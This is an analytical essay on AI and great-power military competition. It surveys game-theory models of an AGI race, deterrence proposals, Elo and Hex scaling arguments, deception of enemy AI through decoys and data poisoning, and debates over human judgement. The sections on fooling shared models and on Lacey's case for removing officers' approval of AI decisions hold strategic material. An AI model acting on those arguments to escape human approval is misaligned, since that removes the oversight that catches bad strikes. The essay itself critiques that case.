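An anonymous blog post, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), raises several objections. If AI improves itself fast enough, a country that survives the first shock may only postpone its defeat, because its countermeasures will always arrive too late. China might also see the protection of American data centres as preparation for a bid for dominance. The post also argues that a new agency for countermeasures would probably not speed anything up, because new defence bureaucracies often add delays. Finally, it says that Frelinger and Mueller doubt that spies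 could detect the approach of AGI, yet propose a new intelligence centre to detect dangerous uses of AI. This objection is the weakest, since an army can see a new drone being tested without knowing how good the model in a laboratory is.

Mazarr proposes a related policy that he calls "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and would keep watching each other and investing enough to avoid falling far behind. Most of the effort would go into protecting infrastructure, improving cyber-security and preparing society for accidents and terrorism involving AI. He argues that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, when nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to strike first and escape retaliation. In his view, a policy of constant readiness to strike first would bring back the danger that secure arsenals had removed.

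Mazarr concedes that the promises alone would achieve little, because the two governments don't trust each other. His proposal also depends on superintelligence arriving in many small steps, and unevenly across fields, so that no single moment offers total dominance. Evidence from 2026 supports uneven progress but gives less support to small steps, at least in hacking, where the Astra models made a sudden jump. The jump still left them far from being able to disarm a nuclear power.

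The policies conflict most directly over whether to protect AI projects from attack. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a secretive, heavily protected race would cause panic, because a follower could no longer stop a leader it feared. Frelinger and Mueller think that leaving projects exposed invites attack. If sole possession of superintelligence allowed one state to dominate the rest, a follower would have good reason to want the leader's data centres to be vulnerable. But because a disarming strike would be so hard, protecting the means of retaliation looks like a safer way to reassure a follower than leaving AI projects exposed, which would give it a standing reason to attack.

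### What RAND's models assume about being first

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) also use game theory to study when countries would race. They model two identical countries that each choose between steady and accelerated development. The first to reach AGI gets a payoff of *A* and the second gets *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the steady country's chance falls to *x*, which is less than half. Acceleration by either country lowers both countries' payoffs by *c*, because it makes a catastrophe more likely.

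A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) from its better chance of coming first, and loses *c*. If the gain is larger than *c*, the countries are in a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each accelerates whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. If *c* is larger, they are in a *coordination game*, in which each prefers steady development as long as it trusts the other to choose it too. The table uses invented payoffs, with *B* = 4 and *x* = 0.3.

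| Payoff for being first (*A*) | Shared cost (*c*) | Both steady | Accelerating alone | Both accelerate | Steady while the other accelerates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 7 | 7.2 | 6 | 4.8 | Both race |
| 10 | 2 | 7 | 6.2 | 5 | 3.8 | Restraint holds if each trusts the other |
| 16 | 2 | 10 | 10.4 | 8 | 5.6 | Both race |

Raising the shared cost from 1 to 2 makes restraint possible, and raising the prize for being first from 10 to 16 makes it impossible again. Katzke and Futerman think the real contest resembles the middle row. They call it a "trust dilemma" because they expect a race to superintelligence to risk great-power war and loss of control over the AI.

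In a second version of the model, the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Restraint is easier if AGI is probably many rounds away, because each country cares more about its returns in the meantime. With the payoffs in the first row and a 10% chance of AGI in each round, steady development has to be worth only about 0.02 more per round than accelerating alone. With a 90% chance, it has to be worth 1.8 more. So if this model is right, restraint gets harder to maintain as both sides come to believe that AGI is close.

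Abraham and colleagues assume that the countries start level, assess the benefits and risks in the same way and can't attack each other. The model therefore can't show what a state that already has a one-year lead would do. They also note that a large advantage from coming second, perhaps because the follower can copy cheaply, would change the result. If that advantage (*B*) were as large as the advantage from coming first (*A*), neither country would gain anything by accelerating.

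*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) includes hostile action. In its simplest game, the United States and China would achieve the most growth by cooperating, but each does better by sabotaging the other. Adding AI "wonder weapons" or the option of a pre-emptive strike makes the rivalry worse. Repeating the game also makes it worse, whereas repetition can support restraint in Abraham and colleagues' model, so governments shouldn't count on learning to cooperate through long rivalry. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds dangers that accumulate for both sides, such as misuse or loss of control.

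*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a third RAND study, simulates economic competition between a leader and a follower after head starts of 3 to 24 months. About a fifth of the simulations returned to parity, whatever the length of the head start. Where investment could adjust quickly, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 46% of runs after a three-month head start, 57% after twelve months and 62% after two years. These percentages aren't forecasts, because Sytsma deliberately tried a very wide range of assumptions, and he left out loss of control. But extending the head start from three months to twelve made much less difference than whether AI progress accelerated further AI progress, as it did in about 96% of the runs where the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's.

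Sytsma also found that a follower achieves much more by intervening while the gap is small, and that little works once an intelligence explosion is under way. He was modelling economies, but a frightened government could apply the same result to a military lead. It would then have the strongest reason to act early, when it knew least about whether the lead was dangerous.

### How a false belief can start a war

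Governments act on the shares they expect, and those expectations may be wrong. In the first example, suppose the leader's share would really fall only to 0.8, but its advisers say 0.5. It goes to war and gets 1.7, when peace could have brought it 1.8. An error about the war itself could do the leader far more harm. If its advisers predict a share of 0.9 and the true figure is 0.6, the war brings 1.1, well below the 1.5 available from peace even if the lead closes. Mueller concludes that beliefs about AGI matter more for stability than how soon it arrives or what it can do.

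The two sides could have opposite reasons to attack: Washington might fear that its lead is about to vanish, while Beijing fears that the lead is about to become permanent. At least one of them must be wrong, but both would feel pressure to act first. A government also doesn't need to believe that AI can be decisive to fear an attack. Chinese leaders could dismiss the idea and still prepare for an attack by an American government that believed it.

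*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants advised the US government during an imagined AI crisis. Those who believed in a first-mover advantage urged more aggressive responses. This suggests that the belief affects advice even when nobody knows whether it is true, though an exercise can't show what a president would do.

Experts disagree about whether moving faster would reduce these mistakes. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period when nobody can tell how close a rival is to AGI, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, replies that racing makes developers neglect safety and security. Openness is the more doubtful part of Kreps's proposal, because a government that expects the winner to take everything has a strong incentive to hide its progress.

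Mueller advises the leader not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its armed forces. He admits that Washington has limited influence over such claims, because companies attract investment by making the boldest ones. He adds that China might not attack even if it believed some of them, because a follower that expects to copy American models and put them to better use would be destroying its own source of ideas.

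## What decides the contest once both sides have comparable AI

If the follower avoids war for long enough, its AI may become about as good as the leader's. Even then, the two countries could fight and one could win. *Comparable AI* here means models that perform about equally well on the same tasks given the same information.

When two countries' laboratories draw level, their AI systems become equal in reasoning, but in war they would rarely have the same information. This is easy to miss because "better intelligence" can mean either better reasoning from the available facts or, as soldiers normally use the phrase, better facts about the enemy. A superb planner with an out-of-date map may send a division to a bridge that no longer exists, a mistake that a mediocre planner with a current map would avoid.

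### When both sides are fast

Suppose Blue and Red each need six hours to respond to a change, and AI cuts Blue's time to one hour. Blue can then act six times in the time Red takes to respond once. If Red gets similar tools, the two sides act at the same pace again, as they did before either had AI. Neither can safely give up the tools, because the other would then be six times faster.

Two sides with equal models may still act at different speeds. If both sides' AI can plan a strike in one minute but Blue also has an officer spend nine minutes approving it, Blue takes ten times as long as a Red that skips approval. Lacey (2026), in *Humanity's Last Order*, expects AI to control the decisive early engagements of wars after 2030. He concludes that any country that keeps people approving its AI's decisions, or even supervising them, will lose. His argument depends on AGI and on fights in which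 minutes matter. Nine minutes could be fatal in missile defence, but they make almost no difference when the troops will take two days to arrive. Officers also stop some bad strikes that a force without approval would carry out.

If both sides remove their officers, neither gains a speed advantage and both take on more risk. In *AI as Strategist*, Mazarr (2026) had Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini respond to one another's moves in strategic scenarios. The results suggested that AI agents could trade dozens of moves a day, and that even models aware of the danger of escalation could be drawn into a spiral towards conflict. He calls this evidence anecdotal because he tried only a few models and scenarios.

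In an interview with the Carnegie Council, Kenneth Payne, a strategy scholar at King's College London, described a similar problem in a RAND wargame played without computers. Players had to imagine that both sides used autonomous systems, but they didn't know how much the enemy left to its machines. As Payne remembered it, they assumed the enemy's system was more likely to escalate than their own, so they felt pressure to escalate first.

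### An attack with two routes

Weisiger argues from game theory that an adaptive enemy limits the value of better judgement. A slightly more detailed version of his argument shows where that limit lies. An attacker can advance along a motorway or a mountain road, and the defender can put its only reserve on either. The table gives invented figures for the attacker's chance of success.

| | Reserve on the motorway | Reserve on the mountain road |
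|---|---|---|
| Attack by the motorway | 10% | 90% |
| Attack by the mountain road | 50% | 30% |

The attacker does best when the motorway is undefended. But if it always took the motorway, the defender would learn to wait there, and the attack would succeed only 10% of the time. Always taking the mountain road would raise that to 30%. The attacker can do better with a *mixed strategy*, which means choosing between the roads at random, with a set probability for each.

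The attacker's best mix is to take the motorway 20% of the time and the mountain road 80%. If the reserve is on the motorway, the attack succeeds with probability 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 50% = 42%. If the reserve is on the mountain road, the probability is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 30% = 42%. Knowing the attacker's mix therefore doesn't help the defender decide where to put the reserve.

Similarly, if the defender puts the reserve on the motorway 60% of the time, either attack succeeds 42% of the time. This is the defender's *minimax* strategy, which minimises the maximum that the attacker can achieve. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the attacker's guaranteed minimum always equals the defender's guaranteed maximum, provided that each side has a finite number of options and one side's gain is the other's loss.

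Once the defender uses this mix, extra reasoning doesn't help the attacker. A superintelligence would succeed 42% of the time, the same as a lieutenant who always took the motorway. Reasoning helps only if the defender makes a mistake. For example, if the defender overprotects the motorway by keeping the reserve there 80% of the time, an attacker that notices can take the mountain road and succeed 46% of the time.

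Information about the reserve is worth much more. The next table assumes that the defender keeps to its 60% mix because it doesn't know the attacker is watching.

| What the attacker knows | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the reserve's position | 42% |
| A report that is right three times in four | 54% |
| The true position every time | 66% |

In this game, a perfect sensor is worth 24 percentage points, compared with 4 for spotting a fairly large mistake. The sensor's value depends partly on secrecy. If the defender discovers that the attacker can always see the reserve, it will always keep the reserve on the motorway, and the attacker's chance will fall from 66% to 50%.

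### Why better reasoning can still win a war

A war has far too many possible moves to be solved like a game with two options on each side. If a commander has ten units and each can do one of five things, there are nearly 10 million combinations for a single move and about 10²¹ for three moves in a row. A computer checking a billion of those three-move sequences a second would need almost 30,000 years, even ignoring the enemy's possible replies.

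Since neither side can calculate the perfect mix, both must approximate it. The side with the better approximation makes fewer mistakes and finds more of its opponent's. It may also find an option the other side never considered, such as a third road, which the other side can't block by randomising between the roads it knows.

Von Neumann's result also doesn't cover a war that both sides could lose. Two nuclear powers share an interest in preventing escalation, so each has to consider what it might offer or reveal to the other as well as how to outguess it.

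### What a small gap is worth

Payne (2018), in the article *Artificial Intelligence* in the journal *Survival*, made the strongest claim about how much small differences between military AI systems matter. He wrote that "marginal quality might prove totally decisive" and that, other things being equal, better AI should comprehensively defeat slightly worse AI.

The Elo ratings that Kokotajlo borrowed from chess give a way to put numbers on "slightly worse". If one player's rating is *d* points higher than the other's, that player's expected score per game is:

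*expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))*

A win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. The table also shows how an advantage grows over nine games, assuming there are no draws and no game affects the next.

| Rating lead | Expected score per game | Chance of winning most of nine games |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 50 | 57% | 67% |
| 100 | 64% | 81% |
| 200 | 76% | 96% |
| 400 | 91% | Over 99.9% |

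A 100-point lead leaves the weaker player a good chance of winning any one game but a fairly poor chance over nine. A small gap in AI should therefore matter most in a war of many separate contests, and less in one decided by a single landing.

The same rating gap can produce different results depending on how often games are drawn. An expected score of 64% could mean 64 wins and 36 losses in 100 games, or 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. Similarly, a slightly better military AI could produce mostly victories or mostly stalemates, depending on how often fighting ends in something like a draw.

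In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how much extra computing power raises a program's rating in Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens to connect their own sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 models on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 with AlphaZero, an algorithm that learns a game by playing against itself. Pairs of saved versions then played each other 1,024 times.

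Between random and perfect play, using ten times as much computing power for training added about 500 rating points. Doubling it therefore adds 500 × log₁₀ 2, or about 150 points. By the Elo formula, that wins 70% of games, which Jones rounds to two-thirds. This resembles a lottery in which each player draws one random number per unit of computing power and the highest number wins, so a player with twice as many draws wins two-thirds of the time.

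If war worked like Hex, Parrack's estimate of a nine-to-one American advantage in AI computing power would be worth about 477 Elo points, enough to win 94% of games, compared with 90% in the lottery. An advantage in computing power stops mattering once both players are perfect, and on a small board perfect play takes little computing power. Larger, more complicated boards left more room for skill. Each one-step increase in board size multiplied the computing power needed for perfect play by seven and added 500 Elo points to the gap between random and perfect play.

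Other games follow a similar rule. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found that playing strength followed a power law in computing power in both Connect Four and Pentago, rising at nearly the same rate. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) adds Oware and checkers, though in some of the games the rule holds only over part of the range. In all of these games both players see the whole board, so the results can't show whether the rule would hold in a war.

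### Why a Hex result doesn't transfer to war

Luck is one reason the 94% would be misleading. If weather, breakdowns and accidents decided half of all battles at random, the side that would otherwise win 70% of them would win only 60%. Hidden information is another reason, because Hex players can always see their opponent's tokens, whereas commanders may have to guess where enemy forces are.

Jones also had each model play both colours equally often, so that neither gained an advantage from its starting position. Armies fight with unequal weapons and territory, so a side with a slightly weaker AI but twice as many missiles may win every time.

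AlphaZero practised under the exact rules of the game it would play, but an army's AI practises in simulations that may model the enemy incorrectly. Elo ratings also assume that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A will usually beat C. Jones points out that this fails in rock-paper-scissors. It could fail in war too. An air-defence AI trained mostly against missiles might comfortably beat an opponent that fires missiles but lose to a weaker one that sends drones.

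Most of these differences reduce the value of better reasoning, but the size of a war increases it because neither side will come close to perfect play. Nobody has measured the net effect, so the Hex figures are best used to compare cases with one another.

### Data, sensors and computers under fire

Grossman and Goldman (2026) argue in *From Data to Victory* that armed forces should aim for "analytic superiority" instead of the most advanced model. They define this as an advantage in collecting and processing data, building models from the data and putting those models into military systems, while stopping the enemy from doing the same. The article appeared in Joint Force Quarterly, published by the US National Defense University.

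One example predates AI. In the Second World War, British controllers used a simple geometric rule called the Tizzy angle to set a fighter's course towards a German bomber. When they knew the bomber's altitude, about 90% of interceptions succeeded. A German officer could have learned the rule in minutes, but he would still have lacked Britain's radar reports and the system that delivered them to controllers in time.

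Another example comes from Iraq in 2007, where the National Security Agency began combining intercepted signals with satellite images and material from raids. By processing the data inside the country, it got information to soldiers in hours or even minutes instead of days or weeks. A rival with equally good software could not have reproduced the results without the data.

Grossman and Goldman also argue that a working model in the field is always more useful in operations than a better one still in the laboratory. That is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show that a "good enough" model will beat a better one when both are in the field. On Zero Energy, the British government's test network, GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded and its successors always did, so only the successors would have been good enough for an attacker with that target.

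Wartime computing power may also differ greatly from the peacetime total. If sabotage, power cuts or broken links took away two-thirds of the stronger side's computing power, a nine-to-one advantage would shrink to three to one. In Hex, this would reduce that side's win rate from 94% to 80%. A side with a less thoroughly trained model can compensate by letting the model search longer for a good move. Jones found that a model with a tenth of the training needed about 15 times as much computing during play to do equally well. Two models that look equal on a benchmark could therefore perform very differently if only one side has enough computing power for long searches during the war.

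Grossman and Goldman end their article with a thought experiment. Blue uses the latest frontier models to advise commanders and organise supplies for a distant war. Red puts small models on mobile phones that connect directly to one another, and uses them to gain an overwhelming advantage in the first 24 hours. They don't say who would win. Red's phones would be very hard to disable with a few strikes, but they couldn't do the most difficult reasoning. Blue's chances would depend heavily on whether its forces, thousands of kilometres away, could still connect to its data centres after the first day.

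### Deceiving the other side's AI

In the game with two roads, a defender that knows the attacker is watching can feed the attacker's sensors a false position, which works better than leaving its reserve on the motorway. If the defender keeps its 60% mix but always makes the reserve appear to be on the road where it isn't, an attacker that believes the report will succeed only 18% of the time, compared with 42% if it had no sensor.

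If only some reports are false, the attacker should believe them as long as more than half are genuine. Otherwise, it should ignore the sensor and go back to choosing at random. The defender therefore gains even if the attacker grows suspicious, because an attacker that stops trusting a perfect sensor loses the 24 points the sensor was worth.

Geist and Blumenthal concluded that AI would favour misdirection. Their case is stronger when the two sides' models are similar, because a trick that fools one model often fools others like it. If an army's model is a close copy of the enemy's, or both come from the same open weights, the army can test thousands of decoys and camouflage patterns on its own model and use the ones that work.

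Such tricks can look absurd to people. In one experiment that Payne described to the Carnegie Council, researchers altered a picture of a turtle so that a computer confidently identified it as a rifle. Engelsberg Ideas' *Will machines make strategy?* describes protesters in San Francisco who stranded driverless cars by placing a traffic cone on the bonnet. Developers can correct either mistake once they know about it, but in war the victim may find out only after the attack.

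Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) warn in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* that common AI architectures leave a force less able to recognise deception and surprise, because everyone sees the situation the same way. Suppose three models each mistake a decoy for a real launcher 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together less than 1% of the time. If they share the same weakness, they could all be wrong together 20% of the time, and their agreement would give the staff false confidence. A force can protect itself by using models from different developers, but only if the developers haven't all trained on the same data.

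An enemy can also corrupt the data before the war. In an example from Grossman and Goldman, Blue builds a better and faster model for writing intelligence assessments, but Red poisons the data it uses. The model still delivers its assessment sooner, but the assessment is wrong, so Blue gains little from the model's better reasoning.

Deception has its own difficulties. A decoy has to look right to cameras, radar and heat sensors at the same time, and the radio traffic around it has to match. The deceiver must also avoid misleading its own forces. AI can help an analyst spot a tank that leaves no tracks, and an army with many independent kinds of sensor is harder to fool than one that depends on satellite photographs.

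### What is left for human judgement

Goldfarb and Lindsay argue in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) that military AI will make people more important. They reason from economics that when a technology gets cheaper, the things people use with it become more valuable, as cheap cars created demand for roads and mechanics. AI makes prediction cheaper, so data, judgement and action, which a decision also needs, become more valuable.

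They use "judgement" to mean deciding what to predict and what to do about the answer. *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, their summary for The National Interest, gives the example of rain. An AI can predict whether it will rain, but a person has to decide whether staying dry is worth the trouble of carrying an umbrella. Similarly, two governments might have identical forecasts that an attack on a port has a 60% chance of success and that 4,000 people would die. One might attack and the other refuse, and a better forecast would not settle which was right.

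Leaders with poor judgement can waste good analysis. Goldfarb and Lindsay attribute Russia's intelligence failures before its 2022 invasion of Ukraine more to the insularity of its leaders than to poor data, and they expect AI could make this problem worse in authoritarian states. But they were writing about machine learning as a tool for prediction. Models can now also propose plans and criticise a commander's assumptions, so AI does part of the work they assigned to humans. Their argument about human judgement still holds for choosing aims and deciding what losses are acceptable.

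M.L.R. Smith, a professor of strategic theory in Canberra, reaches a similar view based on more recent AI in *Strategy and AI, Part I* (Military Strategy Magazine, 2026). He argues that if anyone can generate a sophisticated assessment, producing one may no longer distinguish an expert, and judgement then matters more because analysis is abundant. He leaves open whether AI could eventually exercise judgement itself. If it could, and both sides had such AI, the advantage from better human judgement would shrink as well.

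Part of judgement is telling the AI what to achieve. Payne points out that a military AI might act on what its commanders wanted at the start, what they want now, or what it predicts they will want later. These can differ a great deal, because people often discover how much they care about something only after the fighting starts. A government might order its AI to hold an island, then prefer to negotiate after the first thousand deaths.

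Lacey wants people out of the loop during the fighting, but he also says that officers must understand war as deeply as they can, because they will have to set the commander's intent beforehand. He therefore disagrees with Goldfarb and Lindsay mostly about when people should exercise judgement. Deciding everything in advance saves time but leaves nobody to respond when the aims change, and the time saved is not worth that risk in a war that might turn nuclear.

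Officers also need to know when to disbelieve their AI. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat cite research in which people accepted demonstrably wrong automated recommendations 60 to 80% of the time. Suppose two armies use the same model, and 50 of its 1,000 recommendations are wrong. Officers who accept 80% of the wrong ones will act on 40, while better-trained officers who accept 30% will act on 15. Telling officers to be more sceptical isn't enough, because they may also reject good recommendations. If they reject a fifth of the 950 good ones, they will lose 190 to avoid a few dozen bad ones.

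The US Army War College Press's *Fighting with Data* (2026) likewise holds that decision advantage won't come from replacing military judgement with faster computation. The passage is followed by a note that AI helped to write it.

### Factories

If both sides' weapons have equally good software, numbers matter more. Under Lanchester's square law, 150 drones that fight 100 equally effective ones will win with about 112 left. To match the larger side, the smaller side would need drones that are each 2.25 times as effective. A leader might once have got that advantage from better AI, but when both sides' AI is comparable, it has to come from something else, such as better sensors, explosives or tactics.

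Production matters even more in a long war. If each side loses 10,000 drones a month, and one builds 12,000 while the other builds 8,000, the first side will gain 48,000 drones on the second in a year. China makes most of the world's small commercial drones, so parity in AI would probably favor China over the United States in a war that used up drones at this rate. The United States could still have the advantage in a short war, or in one that depended more on submarines.

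### Do small gaps decide wars, or does parity bring stalemate?

The square law also shows how Payne could be right about small gaps, because a modest advantage in each duel can produce a rout. If Blue's drones have a 100-point Elo advantage, each wins a duel against a Red drone 64% of the time, so Blue destroys about 1.8 Red drones for each one it loses. If 100 drones on each side fight all at once, the law predicts that Blue will destroy every Red drone and have 66 left. Blue might then use its control of the air to win on the ground.

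Payne contrasts this with nuclear weapons, where even a crude arsenal like North Korea's can deter a far more advanced one. He also expects AI to favour attack, because the attacker has the initiative and an AI defender won't have the human tendency to fight harder to keep something than to gain it.

He is much less certain about a war between two states with advanced AI, where he calls the calculus "unclear". A system that is ahead today may also have reached a dead end, and a rival using a different method may overtake it. His claim that small gaps are decisive applies only if other things are equal, and the United States and China would differ in almost every other way.

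Goldfarb and Lindsay expect long wars rather than quick victories. They predict that each side will attack the other's data and try to confuse its decisions, so both will have to put more effort into protecting and coordinating their operations, which will cause more delay and confusion. They also suggested in 2022 that AI was prolonging the war in Ukraine by helping the defenders to resist. Commercial AI played mostly a supporting role then, so this is only weak evidence of what would happen between two armies that rely on AI for most decisions.

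Both views can be right about different kinds of fighting. Small gaps are most likely to be decisive where machines fight machines in many quick contests, as in drone interception or hacking, and the loser has no time to adapt. Stalemate is more likely on the ground, where a competent defender with prepared positions can stop a cleverer attacker. A stalemate also doesn't benefit both sides equally. If a country is trying to land an army on an island, a stalemate means the landing has failed, which is what the island's defenders want.

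Governments may not know in advance which side has the better AI. It takes about 50 games to distinguish a 100-point lead from luck with reasonable confidence. Jones could play each pair of models more than a thousand times, but two armies may meet only once. Payne worries that this uncertainty will encourage brinkmanship, since each government could sincerely believe that its own system is superior. Developers also release new models every few months, so which side has the better AI could change more than once during a year-long war.
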